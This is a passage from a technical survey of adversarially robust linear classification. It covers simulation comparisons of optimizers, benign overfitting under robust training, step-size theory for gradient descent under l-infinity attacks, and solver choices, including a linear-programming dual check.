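They tested the three methods on simulated data with 512 features, labelled by a hidden linear rule, using training sets of 64 to 1,024 examples. For each training set, they ran coordinate descent without an attack to estimate $\varepsilon^*$, the largest radius at which the data were robustly separable. They then trained at fractions of $\varepsilon^*$, stopped coordinate descent and gradient descent at the same training loss, and computed the exact robust error on about 262,000 new examples.

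When the hidden rule used all the features and the inputs were dense, the methods generalized about equally well in ordinary training. In robust training with few examples, all three methods classified every training example correctly under attack, but gradient descent's robust test error was over 20 percentage points higher than that of the other two. When the rule used only about 4 features, coordinate descent and the diagonal network already generalized better than gradient descent without an attack, and robust training widened their lead. The complexity bounds for l1 and l2 budgets predict this widening for sparse rules but, as Tsilivis and colleagues acknowledge, not the 20-point difference for dense ones.

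Coordinate descent's l1 preference gave it no advantage in some settings where the rule used most features but each input had only a few nonzero values, as in text data. Where coordinate descent was more robust, it could still be less accurate on clean inputs. On dense data at half of $\varepsilon^*$, gradient descent had the smaller clean generalization gap. The choice of method does not matter at $\varepsilon^*$, where every robust separator is optimal in every norm.

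Adding training examples can only reduce $\varepsilon^*$, so runs with more data generally faced weaker attacks. The curves therefore do not show how quickly robust error falls with sample size at a fixed attack strength. None of the methods had a tuned budget. Adding one and tuning it on validation data under attack might remove much of the 20-point difference, because the choice among robust separators would no longer depend on gradient descent alone.

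### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

With a single feature, one mislabelled outlier was enough to reverse the classifier that minimizes the hinge loss. But gradient descent can fit wrong labels and still predict well when there are far more features than examples, which is called benign overfitting. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that this can also happen in robust training.

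Their inputs scatter around $\mu$ or $-\mu$ with independent noise in each feature, and at most a fraction η of the labels are wrong. In such high dimensions, the noise in one training input is nearly orthogonal to the noise in every other. The learner can therefore memorize an input's wrong label by using the noise in that input, with little effect on the scores of other inputs.

Apart from constants, the theorem requires:

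- at least $n\|\mu\|_2^2$ and at least $n^2\log n$ features;
- a signal $\|\mu\|_2^2$ above both $\log n$ and $\varepsilon\|\mu\|_{q^*}$;
- a small η, small steps, and an ε below the margin of the training data.

After infinitely many steps, the robust error is then at most

$$\eta + \exp\left(-C\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2 - 4\varepsilon\|\mu\|_{q^*}}{(C' + \varepsilon)\sqrt d} - \varepsilon\,d^{\,\max(0,\,1/2 - 1/q)}\right)^2\right)$$

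for constants $C$ and $C'$, provided that the expression in the inner brackets is positive. The second term in those brackets is the direct effect of the attack on new inputs. With 10,000 features it is ε for an l2 attack, 10ε for $q = 4$ and about 40ε for $q = 10$. It approaches 100ε as $q$ grows, although the theorem covers only finite $q$.

This bound covers only weak attacks when $q$ is large. If all features have the same mean $\mu_j$, it allows an ε of order $\mu_j^2$, ignoring constants. For $d$ = 10,000 and $\|\mu\|_2 = d^{0.3}$, each mean is 0.16, so the bound allows an ε of about 0.025. An attacker needs ε = 0.16 to erase the signal, so the guarantee ends well before robust classification becomes impossible. The gap arises because the memorized noise adds up in the l1 norm of the weights.

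Chen, Cao and Gu also ran simulations with 50 training examples, 10% wrong labels and attacks that included l-infinity shifts of 0.01. Every classifier fitted all its training labels. With $\|\mu\|_2 = d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, the robust error fell toward 10%, the lowest possible with these labels, as the number of features $d$ grew. With $\|\mu\|_2 = d^{0.2}$, the robust error eventually rose.

For a finite number of steps $t$, the bound subtracts a further term of order $\|\mu\|_2\log n/\log t$ inside the brackets. With 10,000 features and $\|\mu\|_2 = d^{0.3}$, this term outweighs the signal until about 50 billion steps, again ignoring constants. The simulations showed benign overfitting after only 1,000 steps, far fewer than the proof requires.

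### Large steps against l-infinity attacks

The early proofs require a step size small enough that the loss falls at every step. According to Feng and Paudice, the result of Li and colleagues requires a step size that shrinks exponentially with $\sqrt d$. They say a 2025 analysis by Lyu and Zhu, which studies the implicit bias through a generalized margin, also requires small steps. Feng and Paudice's 2026 paper allows any constant step size for logistic regression under l-infinity attacks, assuming robustly separable data, no bias term and steps computed from the full training set.

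Their first theorem is that the step size does not change the limit. Gradient descent still approaches the direction identified by Li and colleagues, and the error in direction is at most of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. The earlier bound was of order $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$.

The two points from the table, with ε = 1/4, show that this rate can't be improved in general. The attacker can cancel the second feature of the first point, so the worst-case margins are $w_1/4$ and $(w_1 + w_2)/4$ for positive weights. The first weight grows like $4\ln t$. The second also keeps growing because it helps the second point, but that point's gradient shrinks as its margin rises, so $w_2$ grows only like $4\ln\ln t$. The direction of the weights approaches (1, 0), which a solver would return at once, but $w_2/w_1$ is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

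The second theorem shows that two properties of the loss in ordinary logistic regression do not hold in general for robust training. In ordinary logistic regression, large steps can make the loss jump around at first, but it eventually only falls. Feng and Paudice cite a 2024 result by Wu and colleagues that a step size proportional to the planned number of steps $T$ brings the loss down to about $1/T^2$, compared with $1/T$ for a fixed small step. In robust training, for every ε between 0 and 2 and every $T$ above 64/ε, there is a robustly separable data set on which the loss after $T$ steps stays above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training on that data set continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often.

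Gradient descent has trouble keeping a weight at zero. Suppose a feature has value 0.1 on the only training example, which has label +1, and ε = 0.5. A step of size $h$ lowers the weight by $0.4hp$ when it is positive and raises it by $0.6hp$ when it is negative, where $p$ is the magnitude of the loss's derivative with respect to the worst-case margin. The weight therefore keeps jumping across zero. One such weight does little harm, but many of them can add substantially to $\|w\|_1$, and an attack can reduce the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$.

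The data set in the proof has a single example with one feature of value 2 and $16T^4$ features of value $1/(4T^2)$. For $T$ = 1,000, that is 16 trillion features, so the theorem does not imply failure on data of ordinary size. On any fixed data set, the loss still falls roughly like $1/t$. The theorem rules out any guarantee that holds for all robustly separable data sets after the same number of steps.

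The learner can also avoid this counterexample by deleting, before training, any feature that is at most ε in absolute value on every training example, since a nonzero weight on such a feature can't raise any worst-case margin. This leaves only the feature of value 2, and gradient descent then works.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studied a related problem, stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss under l2 attacks, with a fresh Gaussian example at each step. Constant step sizes cause trouble here too, because none guarantees that the weights move steadily closer to the minimizer, whereas some do in ordinary least squares without noise. Sabelli also showed that the attack acts like an l2 penalty whose strength changes during training, which helps explain why robust training is sensitive to the step size.

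### Specialized solvers and the linear program

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) described robust linear regression as convex but inefficient to solve, and suggested developing specialized methods like those for the lasso, which is ordinary regression with an l1 penalty. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* proposed such methods in 2024. Its regression method solves a sequence of problems with a squared l2 penalty. Its classification method adds variables to the problem and trains the weights by projected gradient descent.

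We can see how an added variable helps by writing $s$ for the norm and solving

$$\min_{w,s}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\bigl(1 + e^{-y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle + \varepsilon s}\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_1 \le s.$$

The objective is now smooth, and the nonsmooth l1 norm appears in the constraint. When a gradient step violates the constraint, the projection shrinks every weight by the same amount, sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, and raises $s$. On Feng and Paudice's counterexample, the first projection sets all the tiny features' weights to zero, where they stay, so their lower bound for plain subgradient descent does not extend to every gradient method.

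The best solver depends partly on how accurate the answer must be. For the hinge loss with a budget, the standard error bound for subgradient descent shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, so one more correct digit can take 100 times as many steps, while an interior-point method needs only a few more Newton steps. High accuracy is often unnecessary, because with 1,000 test examples the uncertainty in the robust error is a few percentage points.

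A linear programming solver is still preferable when the data have at most a few thousand examples or features and the user wants the exact optimum for the hinge loss with an l1 budget. It has no step size to tune, returns a proof of optimality, and copes better with data that are barely separable at the given ε. In the earlier two-point example with ε = 0.3, the shortest weights that give both points a worst-case margin of 1 are (10, 20), so γ is 1/22.4. Feng and Paudice's guarantee on the growth of the weights depends on $h\gamma^2t/2$, which reaches 1 only after $1{,}000/h$ steps, whereas a solver handles this problem immediately. Tsilivis and colleagues also found coordinate descent difficult to run at large ε, although it converges to the solution of a linear program.

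For larger problems, we can run a gradient method and check the result with the dual program. For a classifier without bias, set $\alpha_i = p_i/n$, where the $p_i$ are the hinge loss's pulls averaged over many steps, and write $A = \sum_i\alpha_i$. The smallest permitted multiplier for the budget is then

$$\mu = \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_j\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_iy_ix_{ij}\Bigr| - \varepsilon A\Bigr),$$

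and no classifier within the l1 budget has a robust risk below $A - W\mu$. This check costs about as much as one gradient step. If the current risk is 0.31 and the bound is 0.30, a linear programming solver could lower the risk by at most 0.01.
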